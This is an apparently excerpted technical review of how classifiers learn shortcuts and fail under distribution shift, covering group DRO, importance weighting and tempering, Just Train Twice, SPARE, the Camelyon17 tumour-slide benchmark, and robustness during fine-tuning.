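On Waterbirds, a strong L2 penalty also made group DRO work, and it reduced average accuracy less than early stopping did. With a penalty 10,000 times the default strength, group DRO reached 84.6 percent on the worst group and 96.6 percent on average, a loss of 0.8 points of average accuracy instead of 4.2. The same penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy to 21.3 percent. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C a constant to tune, gives small groups more weight in training because they overfit most. Combined with the strong penalty, this adjustment raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5 percent but lowered its average accuracy to 93.7 percent. On MultiNLI, early stopping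 helped but a stronger L2 penalty did not.

### How group weights lose their effect

Group DRO needs early stopping or a strong penalty because a large network can fit every training example. Once it does, the loss L_g is close to zero for every group, and so are both the average loss, which ERM minimises, and the maximum, which group DRO minimises. On CelebA, long runs under ERM and group DRO ended with the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1 percent. Both models had fitted nearly all of the blond men in the training set, but they had memorised the individual examples and learned little that generalised to new ones.

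The same thing happens to *importance weighting*, an older method that multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight, for instance the inverse of its group's frequency. Take the exponential loss, e^(−m), where the margin m is the model's output times the correct label. With weight k the loss becomes

k·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln k)).

Training therefore treats the example as if its margin were smaller by ln k, or about 5.5 for a weight of 256. A reduction of that size dominates training while typical margins are around 5. But with no penalty on the model's parameters, margins keep growing after the model has fitted the data, and the fixed reduction matters less and less. For linear classifiers on separable data, the direction of the parameter vector eventually depends only on where the training points lie. Margins grow slowly at that stage, so the effect of example weighting should also fade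 slowly, and most slowly for large weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this pattern in real networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear relation to that number. Networks trained with different class weights gave the same label to individual images about as often as networks trained from different random starting points did. The effect of the weights faded long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy, and it faded more slowly for extreme weights. When BERT was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, the effect took over 100 epochs to settle, but BERT is usually fine-tuned for only three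 or four. Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT therefore already stops early, and the weights may seem to work only because of this.

An L2 penalty preserved some of the weights' effect, presumably because it stops the margins from growing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not limit the margins, did not preserve the effect. Networks with batch normalisation, a rescaling of activations between layers, also stayed sensitive to the weights, though Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which may be part of why the long group DRO run on Waterbirds kept a 17-point lead over ERM. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same network kept no lead on CelebA. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of why the weights' effect fades, based on the solutions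 that gradient descent tends to reach.

Byrd and Lipton's experiments reweight classes and contain no shortcut, so they don't explain why a model relies on the shortcut once the effect of the weights has faded. Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, propose that training leads to the one that requires memorising the fewest examples. A network that uses the background has to memorise only the few birds on unusual backgrounds. If the bird is harder to recognise than the background, a network that uses the bird has to memorise every ambiguous bird, which could be many more.

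They tested this by varying the size of the model while giving every group equal total weight. On CelebA, the narrowest version of a small image network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group accuracy was 74.4 percent. Wide versions fit all of it, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40 percent, even as their average accuracy improved. In synthetic data, larger models did worse on the worst group only if the majority groups were much bigger than the minority groups and the shortcut was clearer than the core feature. When they replaced the shortcut with noise or made the groups equal in size, larger models did better. These results agree with what Nagarajan and colleagues found for linear classifiers on digits.

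If the problem is the number of majority examples, one can discard most of them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that a large model trained on a balanced subset, with less than 5 percent of the data, performed about as well as a small model trained on all the data with reweighting, both on average and on the worst group. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that removing examples from a class had a lasting effect, while the effect of reweighting faded during training. However, a large model trained on the subset has lower average accuracy than one trained on all the data.

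### A theorem about fitting everything

These experiments leave open the possibility that some cleverer objective could fit all the training data and still ignore the shortcut. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in one simple setting no method can. An example with label y = ±1 has the form

x = y(μ_c + θμ_s) + noise,

where μ_c is the direction of the core feature, μ_s that of the shortcut, and the two are at right angles. The number θ says how the shortcut relates to the label in a given *environment*, such as a hospital. The learner gets examples from two environments and knows which example came from which. In the first, θ is 1. In the second it can be zero, positive or, within a limit set by the sample sizes and the margin, negative. The test is the error under the worst θ between −1 and 1, so a good classifier must ignore the shortcut.

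The theorem assumes a linear classifier, Gaussian noise, more than 65 examples from each environment, and a positive margin on every training example. The learner does not know the directions μ_c and μ_s, which are random. For any such sample sizes and any margin below a stated limit, there is then a choice of signal strengths, noise level and number of inputs for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99 percent:

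1. A particular two-stage method finds a classifier with a worst-case error as small as one likes.
2. It is possible to separate the training data with the required margin.
3. Every classifier that a learning method obtains from the data and that separates them with that margin has a worst-case error of at least one half.

The reason is that there are many more input dimensions than examples, so the noise in each training example points in its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. To get a margin on an example, a classifier has to put some weight on that example's noise direction. Doing this for every example in the first environment also adds up the shortcut component they share. If the shortcut is strong enough relative to the core feature, the classifier puts at least as much weight on the shortcut as on the core, and some θ between −1 and 0 then cancels the core's contribution.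 Some classifiers fit every example and ignore the shortcut, including the core direction μ_c, but no method can tell from the data which of the many perfect fits is μ_c.

The two-stage method avoids this problem by not fitting every training example. It splits the data in half and uses one half to train a separate classifier for each environment. It uses the other half only to choose how to combine the two classifiers, under the constraint that examples with a positive label get the same average score in both environments. This second step fits only two numbers, which is far too few to memorise the examples.

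The theorem proves that suitable signal strengths exist, including some where the shortcut is stronger than the core feature by a constant factor. It doesn't prove that every dataset behaves this way, and it doesn't cover networks with hidden layers. It shows that a model that fits the whole training set can't be guaranteed to ignore the shortcut, but not that a model stopped early will ignore it. Wald and colleagues also ran simulations that are closer to practice. They trained linear models with five methods meant to remove shortcuts, including group DRO, on 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. With few input features, the methods clearly beat ERM. As the number of features grew, all five came to fit the training set perfectly, and their advantage faded. In a second test, on Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalise the rate of missed waterbirds across backgrounds stopped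 working once the model had about 1,000 features and could fit the whole training set. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the gap between backgrounds by a fifth on average, regardless of the number of features.

### Tempering as an alternative to stopping

Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, try to keep reweighting effective in a fully trained network. Instead of multiplying an example's loss by a weight, they multiply its margin m by a group-dependent factor f, so that the loss is e^(−fm). A weight has the same effect as shifting the margin by a fixed amount, whereas the effect of f grows with the margin. Two groups have equal loss when their margins are inversely proportional to their factors. If f for waterbirds on land is half that for the other groups, training will push towards twice the margin on them, however large margins become. Lu and colleagues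 prove that gradient flow on a broad class of networks tends toward solutions with margins in these proportions. Memorising a minority example then takes larger network parameters than before, and learning the core feature may become the easier way to fit the data.

When the groups are just two classes of unequal size, their error bound suggests setting f in proportion to the square root of the class size. A class 100 times smaller would get ten times the margin. They found no formula for shortcuts, because the best factor also depends on how clear the core feature is relative to the shortcut. Developers therefore have to tune it.

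Without a strong L2 penalty, tempering reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7 percent on Waterbirds, 89.1 on CelebA and 75.9 on MultiNLI. Group DRO with early stopping had reached 86.0, 88.3 and 77.7. With larger networks, tempering was more accurate than group DRO on both datasets tested, scoring 90.6 percent to 87.4 on CelebA and 78.9 to 76.9 on MultiNLI.

Lu and colleagues do not report average accuracies for these shortcut benchmarks, so the comparison leaves out the ID cost. When they varied the width of a network on CelebA, they still used a stopping signal, keeping the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. That epoch came later with tempering than with ERM or importance weighting, which supports the claim that tempered networks tolerate longer training. Tempering gave its best result, 86.7 percent, at the largest width, while importance weighting peaked at 85.0 percent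 with a much narrower network. Wald and colleagues' theorem still applies to a tempered linear classifier that fits every training example, so on some datasets no choice of f would help.

### Using the early model to find the exceptions

Group labels for every training example are expensive, but they don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a label for lipstick, added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, and ran group DRO with a strong L2 penalty on the resulting 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent using the correct labels and 37.8 percent for ERM. This suggests that a rough guess at the groups might be enough. The failure of ERM after one epoch offers a way to make that guess, because if an early model follows the shortcut, the examples it gets wrong are mostly those where the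 shortcut misleads.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn this into a method with four steps:

1. Train a model with ERM for T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong, the *error set*.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model with ERM on the new set.

On Waterbirds, the first model's error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This group made up 19 percent of the error set, compared with 1.2 percent of the training data. The rest of the set came from other groups, including waterbirds on water, which the model misclassified, probably because waterbirds are rare. Removing the examples from these other groups lowered the second model's worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 80.7 percent. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from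 the same group made little difference. The error set thus works as a crude substitute for group labels, and its mix of groups matters more than the particular images in it.

The first model must stop at the right time, since a model that has memorised everything makes no errors to collect. On Waterbirds the method worked best with T between 40 and 60 epochs and did worse at 20 and at 100. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model had failed after a single epoch, so "early" does not mean a fixed number of epochs. Liu and colleagues tuned T together with the learning rate and the L2 penalty, which affect how fast a network learns and how much it can memorise. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 77.1 percent when they recomputed the error set from the second model every 10 epochs instead of keeping it fixed.

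*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPARE, a method that separates examples much earlier in training. SPARE trains a network for one or two epochs, then clusters the examples in each class by the network's outputs. At this stage the network confidently classifies waterbirds on water as waterbirds, but not waterbirds on land, so the two fall into different clusters. SPARE then trains with ERM, sampling examples from small clusters more often than it samples those from large ones. Unlike a list of errors, the clusters preserve the difference between a hesitant correct prediction and a confident one.

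Yang and colleagues also give a condition for when this should work. They prove that at the start of training in a two-layer network, as in the two-feature model, a feature's size and reliability determine how fast the network learns it. In an example with two classes of equal size, the core feature always matches the label and the shortcut matches it 95 percent of the time. The network then learns the shortcut faster at first if the shortcut's squared size is more than 11 percent larger than the core feature's.

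The next table lists the average test accuracy of these methods, followed by their worst-group test accuracy. The group DRO row comes from Sagawa and colleagues' tuned runs. Each of the other two methods is listed below the ERM baseline from its own paper.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, all training groups labelled | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
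| ERM, Liu and colleagues | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.4 / 67.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3 / 86.7 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 78.6 / 72.6 |
| ERM, Yang and colleagues | 97.3 / 62.6 | 94.9 / 47.7 | not tested |
| SPARE | 96.2 / 91.6 | 91.1 / 90.3 | not tested |

Just Train Twice lowers average accuracy by between 3.8 and 7.6 points relative to its ERM baseline. SPARE lowers it by 1.1 points on Waterbirds and 3.8 on CelebA, and its worst-group accuracy matches or slightly exceeds that of group DRO. These drops come from training the second model on a changed mix of examples. They differ from the ID accuracy lost by predicting with an early checkpoint, because neither method uses its early model to make predictions.

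SPARE's advantage was larger on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object, such as a fireplug or a cow, act as shortcuts for predicting the type of car. SPARE reached 76.9 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 55.8 percent for Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice tended to reduce reliance on one shortcut but increase reliance on the other, because it found too few examples where the shortcuts fail and had to repeat them many times.

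The latest method of this kind, from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), uses the network's early learning of the shortcut to decide which training data to keep. It first trains a deliberately biased network, raising the weight of the lowest-loss examples after every epoch so that the network relies increasingly on the shortcut. It then trains a second network that learns little from examples the first already gets right. An example's average loss in the first network measures how badly the shortcut fits it, and its average loss in the second measures how hard its core feature is to recognize. The method selects 10 percent of the training data, starting with examples that have a misleading shortcut.

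ERM on that tenth of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9 percent, compared with 81.2 percent for ERM on the full dataset. Average accuracy fell from 98.0 to 92.8 percent. A random tenth with equal numbers from each group did slightly better, with a worst-group accuracy of 92.7 percent and an average of 93.7 percent, but drawing it requires group labels. The selection seems to work on Waterbirds mainly by balancing the groups, much as in the experiments of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues. On MetaShift, another image dataset with a known shortcut, the method beat the balanced random sample by nine points.

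The ERM baselines vary widely between papers and should be treated with some caution. Worst-group accuracy for ERM on Waterbirds is 60.0 percent in the founding experiment, 62.6 and 72.6 percent in the two papers on early detectors, and 81.2 percent in the 2026 paper, which gives the two classes equal weight. That spread is larger than most of the differences between competing methods, so a gain over ERM in one paper is hard to compare with a gain in another.

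### When the shortcut does not come first

All these methods assume that the first model learns the shortcut before the core feature. Liu and colleagues observed this in their datasets and listed the reason as an open question. The assumption is weakest on MultiNLI, which also had the smallest gain. There, the worst group was only 2.2 times as common among the first model's errors as in the training data, compared with 15.9 times on Waterbirds. Qiu and colleagues found that networks often learn both features over the same stretch of training, which also suggests that an early phase of learning only the shortcut is not guaranteed.

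Just Train Twice could fail in Example A of the two-feature model. An early model there relies mainly on the core feature, so it misclassifies the 15 percent of examples where that feature misleads. The shortcut is right on 95 percent of those examples. If Just Train Twice repeated them about six times, the core feature would be right only half the time in the new training set and would carry no information about the label, while the shortcut would still be right 95 percent of the time. The second model would therefore learn to rely on the shortcut alone.

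A validation set with group labels protects against this. Setting λ to 1 turns the method back into ERM, so a developer who can measure worst-group accuracy would notice that repeating the errors lowers it. Liu and colleagues depended on such a set throughout. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 percent on CelebA, both below their ERM baseline. Tuning for the average tended to select more epochs and weaker penalties. With only 119 labelled Waterbirds images, the method still reached 86.9 percent, but with half as many it fell to 76.0 percent.

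SPARE depends less on these labels because its theory narrows the search to the first few epochs. Yang and colleagues tested it by training a network from scratch on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and no known shortcuts. They inspected the clusters after two, four, six and eight epochs and noticed that one cluster consisted largely of insects on green leaves. The network was also mistaking many frogs for insects. Balancing the clusters raised accuracy on the frogs in the minority group from 80.8 to 92.3 percent and lowered overall accuracy from 96.0 to 95.4 percent. Instead of labels, the method needed a person to look at the pictures and recognise the leaf as a shortcut.

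## Tumour slides from a new hospital, followed epoch by epoch

Group labels don't help when the new data belong to none of the old groups, as when a hospital starts using a tumour detector trained on slides from elsewhere. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for real-world distribution shifts, includes a test of this case called Camelyon17. It consists of 455,954 small image patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes, taken at five hospitals from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. The classifier has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue.

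Three hospitals supply the training set and an ID validation set of 33,560 patches. A fourth supplies an OOD validation set of 34,904 patches, and a fifth supplies an OOD test set of 85,054. Laboratories stain tissue to make the cells visible, and differences in staining are probably the main difference between the hospitals' images. Unlike Waterbirds, the dataset has no named shortcut, but a plausible one is a colour cue that separates tumour from normal tissue in the three training hospitals' slides but not in a fourth hospital's.

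*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran the standard baseline, training DenseNet-121, a common image network, from scratch for ten epochs. The selected checkpoint's accuracy fell from 96.6 percent on in-distribution validation data to 78.7 and 67.3 percent at the two held-out hospitals. Because these results come from a single checkpoint, they don't show whether a different stopping time would have done better.

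### Ten networks and ten stopping times

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tracked in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy during training. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the benchmark's creators had trained from different random seeds. In each network they froze everything except the last layer, gave that layer new random weights, and retrained it by ERM for one to ten epochs. They used ten seeds for the new layer, which gave 1,000 classifiers (10 networks × 10 seeds × 10 training lengths).

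As a network trained for more epochs, its in-distribution accuracy rose and its out-of-distribution accuracy fell. This happened in nearly all of the ten networks, and changing the random seed for the new last layer made little difference.

Because the features were frozen, the loss of OOD accuracy must come from changes in the classifier's weights. This fits the suggestion by Izmailov and colleagues that late training puts more weight on the shortcut without erasing the core feature. It also resembles example A of the two-feature model, in which the shortcut grows relative to the core feature as training continues. But even the one-epoch classifiers used features from a full training run, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the whole network were stopped early.

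The effect is also small. Teney and colleagues had to zoom in on windows about two points wide on each axis to make it visible, with OOD accuracy measured at the validation hospital. Stopping the last layer early therefore lowered ID accuracy by at most a couple of points and raised OOD accuracy by at most a couple. The ten networks differed much more from one another, with windows centred at OOD accuracies from about 80 to 88 percent, so a developer who could measure OOD accuracy would gain more from choosing the right network than the right epoch.

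With about 35,000 validation patches, a one-point difference would normally be well beyond chance. However, the 50 slides come from five hospitals, an average of ten each, and patches from the same slide look alike. The decline is probably real for these slides, since all checkpoints were tested on the same patches, but ten slides are a weak basis for predicting results at another hospital.

### Forcing the classifiers apart

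ERM classifiers on the same features end up close together, which makes any trend hard to see. Teney and colleagues therefore also trained last layers in sets of 24, with an extra term in the loss that pushes the members of a set to rely on different features:

total loss = classification loss + λ Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ, summed over all training examples and all pairs i < j.

Here ∇gᵢ is the gradient of classifier i's largest output with respect to the frozen features, and λ was 10. For a linear classifier, this gradient is the weight vector of the predicted class. If two classifiers use the same features in the same way, their weight vectors have a large positive dot product, so minimising the sum drives the vectors apart.

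The resulting 24,000 classifiers covered a much wider range of ID accuracy, which made the inverse pattern obvious. In several networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak, then fell as ID accuracy rose further. Past the peak, some classifiers were several points less accurate on ID data than others but clearly more accurate at the new hospital.

These classifiers show that the same features allow better trade-offs, but not that early stopping reaches them. Teney and colleagues chose λ and the number of copies because these settings gave a wide range of ID accuracies, and an ordinary ERM run passes through only a small part of that range. Methods that build in knowledge about the task have beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments, so the trade-off is not inherent to tumour detection.

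### Why earlier studies saw the two accuracies rise together

The result was surprising because large studies had found the opposite. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. They rescaled both axes with the *probit* function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and on most of their datasets the points then lay close to a rising line. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.7 percent of the variance.

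They also derived the line in a simple model. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud, and the shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by a and the spread of the clouds by g. For a linear classifier,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (a/g) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

With a = 0.7 and g = 1, raising ID accuracy from 90 to 95 percent raises OOD accuracy from 81.5 to 87.5 percent. The shift may also move the class centres in another direction, which the theorem assumes is random and independent of the classifier. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights, so movement along it barely affects predictions. Shortcuts violate this assumption because the shift changes a feature that the classifier has learned to weight.

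Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, including Camelyon17. They found a clear linear increase in OOD accuracy with ID accuracy on only some pairs. On others, networks with nearly the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, OOD accuracy was poor throughout, or the two showed no visible relation. They never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, and they advised developers to focus on improving ID accuracy. Accuracy on a separate held-out OOD dataset, where one was available, predicted OOD accuracy even better than ID accuracy did.

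Teney and colleagues argue that these studies missed the inverse pattern because of the models they compared. To show this, they kept only their own ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks in one plot. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical line of points with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had found. Fixing the number of epochs removes the variation that produces the trend, and pooling the networks hides what is left because the differences between seeds are much larger.

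This explains the results of Wenzel and colleagues fairly well. For each architecture, they used four combinations of learning rate and number of epochs, chosen in advance to include the best-performing models, so their results were unlikely to include early checkpoints.

Miller and colleagues evaluated CIFAR-10 networks after every epoch and found that early stopping moved a network along the line relating in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but not above it. They found the same on four other shifts, including satellite images from later years. On all these datasets, an earlier checkpoint had lower accuracy on both kinds of data. Camelyon17 was an exception to the linear pattern. Among models with 95 percent ID accuracy there, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50 percent (chance level) to 95 percent. The range stayed wide when they averaged each model's results over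 ten training runs, but strong data augmentation narrowed it.

Selecting models by ID accuracy can hide a trade-off too. Teney and colleagues give the example of Spawrious, a benchmark on which Lynch and colleagues (2023) found no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All the methods Lynch and colleagues compared had ID accuracies of 98 to 99 percent, because they had tuned the methods for ID accuracy. With so little variation in ID accuracy, a correlation in either direction would be hard to detect.

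### From mild to severe shifts

To reconcile the conflicting findings, Teney and colleagues propose that the relation between the two accuracies depends on how severe the shift is.

| Shift | Typical pattern across models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | ID and OOD accuracy rise together | ImageNet, tested on a newly collected version |
| Larger | OOD accuracy varies widely at similar ID accuracy, or shows no trend | training on sketches, testing on photographs |
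| Severe | OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises | Camelyon17 |
| Extreme | OOD accuracy is low for every model | training on infographics, testing on quick drawings |

A larger shift should turn more of the useful features into shortcuts. Under a mild shift, nearly everything the model learns still works, so longer training helps on both in-distribution and shifted data. Almost nothing works under an extreme shift, so no stopping time can help. Early stopping would therefore help only under intermediate shifts.

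Teney and colleagues call the ordering informal, and it is largely circular. They have no separate measure of severity, so Camelyon17 counts as severe largely because of the pattern that severity is supposed to explain. The size of the shift may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the two-feature model, the same change to the shortcut produced a trade-off in example A but none in example B, where the core feature alone could predict the label. A developer would need some labelled OOD data to choose a stopping time from the table, and could use that data to compare the checkpoints directly.

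### Paper abstracts, Waterbirds and three other datasets

Teney and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five more datasets and report finding it in four. For these five, they used ordinary training methods without the diversity term, ran each method with ten seeds, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch.

In WildTime-arXiv, models assign the abstract of a scientific paper to one of 172 subject categories, and the OOD abstracts come from a different period than the training data. The experiments used a small version of BERT, fine-tuned with ERM and several alternatives, such as balancing the classes or mixing pairs of examples. Higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, both across the seeds and epochs of each method and between methods. One likely shortcut is to rely on how common each category was in the training period, which improves accuracy on abstracts from that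 period but causes errors once the popularity of subjects has changed.

The Waterbirds experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, either fine-tuning it or training a linear classifier on its frozen features. In both versions, higher ID accuracy went with lower worst-group accuracy. This seems to contradict the group-label experiments, in which ERM stopped after one epoch had a worst-group accuracy of only 6.7 percent.

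"Early" refers to different stopping times in the two experiments. Sagawa and colleagues fixed the stopping time in advance at one epoch, while Teney and colleagues chose the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy after the full run. Both results would follow if worst-group accuracy starts near zero, rises to a peak, and then declines while ID accuracy is still slowly rising. Finding the peak requires group labels, and stopping well before it is worse than training to the end.

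The marked epochs would show an apparent trade-off even if ID and OOD accuracy only fluctuated at random from epoch to epoch. By definition, the epoch with the best OOD accuracy is at least as good on OOD data as the epoch with the best ID accuracy, and no better on ID data. Evidence of a real trade-off therefore has to come from the size of the gap and from trends across many epochs. Teney and colleagues give plots for these datasets but no table of gaps.

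The other three datasets give weaker support:

- On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and mentions of religion or gender act as shortcuts, the trade-off was clear when they fine-tuned the language model but minimal when they trained only a linear classifier on frozen features.
- On yearbook portraits from different periods, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
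- On hospital readmission records, they mostly rose together, and choosing the epoch by OOD performance gave at best a marginal gain.

Four out of five is therefore a generous count. The CivilComments result also limits what we can conclude from Camelyon17 about where in the network the damage happens. Retraining the last layer was enough to reduce OOD accuracy on tumour slides, but on comments most of the loss appeared only when the features could change too.

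### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts

The disagreement may be due more to the choice of test datasets than to the models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut. When these conditions hold, the strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show that correlation, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuited to measuring shortcut use. If they are right, the many positive correlations in earlier studies are evidence that the test data contained few harmful shortcuts, and we can learn little from them about what happens when one is present.

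This is a good reason not to generalise from CIFAR-10 to a new hospital, but it doesn't establish how often harmful shortcuts occur in practice. If a researcher keeps only the benchmarks where out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't rise with in-distribution accuracy, they have selected for cases in which a trade-off is possible.

An average over the OOD data can also hide a trade-off. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the OOD data for subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They selected the examples using one set of models and measured the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on others, so that the result would not just reflect quirks of the first set. In a large chest X-ray dataset, the correlation was 0.86 over all images but −0.60 over a subset containing 77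 percent of them.

A study of 944 models on Camelyon17 found subsets of patches on which accuracy tended to fall as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose, with correlations of −0.3 or lower. These subsets covered about 25 percent of the patches from one held-out hospital and 40 percent from the other. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, since accuracy on the most frequently misclassified examples had almost no correlation with ID accuracy. A hospital could therefore adopt a model with better average accuracy and get worse results on a large share of its slides. The models differed in architecture, pretraining and training settings, so the study doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint of the same model would do better on those patches.

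### Wrong labels as another cause

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, deliberately produced an inverse correlation between ID and OOD accuracy by combining a shortcut with wrong labels. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the type of building or land use, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels, despite the shortcut, and positive but weaker among networks that had not fitted all the corrupted labels they were trained on.

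Their explanation is that a network memorises a wrong label by putting weight on features that have nothing to do with the task. Each such weight may be harmless in distribution, but a shift that moves many of these features at once can overwhelm the core feature. Suppose a linear classifier puts a weight of size 1 on n irrelevant features, and the shift moves each of them by m on average in the direction that hurts, with independent variation of size s. If the classifier's output for a correctly classified example is at most C, and nm is larger than C, their theorem says that the shift makes it misclassify that example with probability at least

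1 − exp(−(nm − C)² / (2ns²)).

With m = 0.5, s = 1 and C = 10, this is 71 percent for 40 irrelevant features and over 99.9 percent for 100. The theorem assumes that the shift pushes against the classifier's weights, which may not be true of a new dataset. In the simulations with wrong labels, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because it also added more wrong labels to memorise.

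Early stopping may therefore have a second benefit, since a network that stops training before it has memorised the wrong labels puts less weight on irrelevant features. The satellite experiment supports this only loosely. The networks that had not fitted all their training data included narrower and more strongly regularised networks as well as early-stopped ones, so a positive correlation across the group doesn't show that stopping early improved any particular network's OOD accuracy.

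Memorised labels are also unlikely to explain the decline on Camelyon17. In the 2026 rerun, the baseline network correctly classified 96.8 percent of its training patches and 96.6 percent of in-distribution validation patches, so it had memorised very little.

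## Fine-tuning pretrained image classifiers

A developer with a few thousand bird photographs usually starts with a network already trained on a large image collection (*pretraining*), replaces its last layer with a new one for the task, and continues training on the photographs (*fine-tuning*). The network has useful features before fine-tuning begins, so stopping early might preserve them.

The one-weight formula for gradient flow changes accordingly. If the weight starts at a pretrained value w₀ instead of zero, then

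w(t) = w* + e^(−st)(w₀ − w*).

At st = 0.1, the weight has moved only 10 percent of the way from its pretrained value to the value that best fits the new data. In fine-tuning, early stopping therefore acts like a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights, which helps under a shift if those weights already work on the shifted data. But the new last layer usually starts with random weights, so the classifier is useless until that layer has trained for a while.

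### Effective robustness

Most studies of fine-tuning measure effective robustness. For a model f it is

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)),

where acc_in and acc_out are the ID and OOD accuracies and β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend across ordinary models predicts at ID accuracy x. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fit the trend as a straight line after transforming both accuracies with logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)). For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, their line is

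logit(β(x)) = 0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896.

In an invented example, an early checkpoint scores 70 percent on ImageNet and 61 percent on ImageNet-V2, and a late one scores 80 and 69 percent. The line predicts ImageNet-V2 accuracies of 57.2 percent for the early checkpoint and 68.8 percent for the late one. The early checkpoint therefore has 3.8 points of effective robustness and the late one has 0.2, but the late one is 8 points more accurate on ImageNet-V2.

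### A gain that fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. They took six standard networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned Big Transfer models, which are ResNets that Google had pretrained on up to 300 million images, on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They tested the ImageNet versions on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual positions and settings) and ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes).

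Effective robustness started near zero, peaked partway through fine-tuning, and then declined. By the end, none remained on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks with the same architectures trained from random initial weights never rose significantly above the line. This agrees with Miller and colleagues, who found that early stopping moved networks along the line. Changing the learning rate or the loss function made little difference.

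More varied pretraining data and larger networks generally gave higher peaks. An earlier round of fine-tuning can also reduce robustness before training on the final task begins. A model pretrained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet peaked about one point lower on CIFAR-10.1 if it had first been fine-tuned on the 1,000-class version.

In these experiments, ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness fell, because OOD accuracy rose more slowly than expected from the trend. Keeping the checkpoint with peak effective robustness would therefore have meant lower accuracy on both kinds of data. On Camelyon17, by contrast, OOD accuracy itself fell during training, so an early checkpoint had higher OOD accuracy in exchange for lower ID accuracy.

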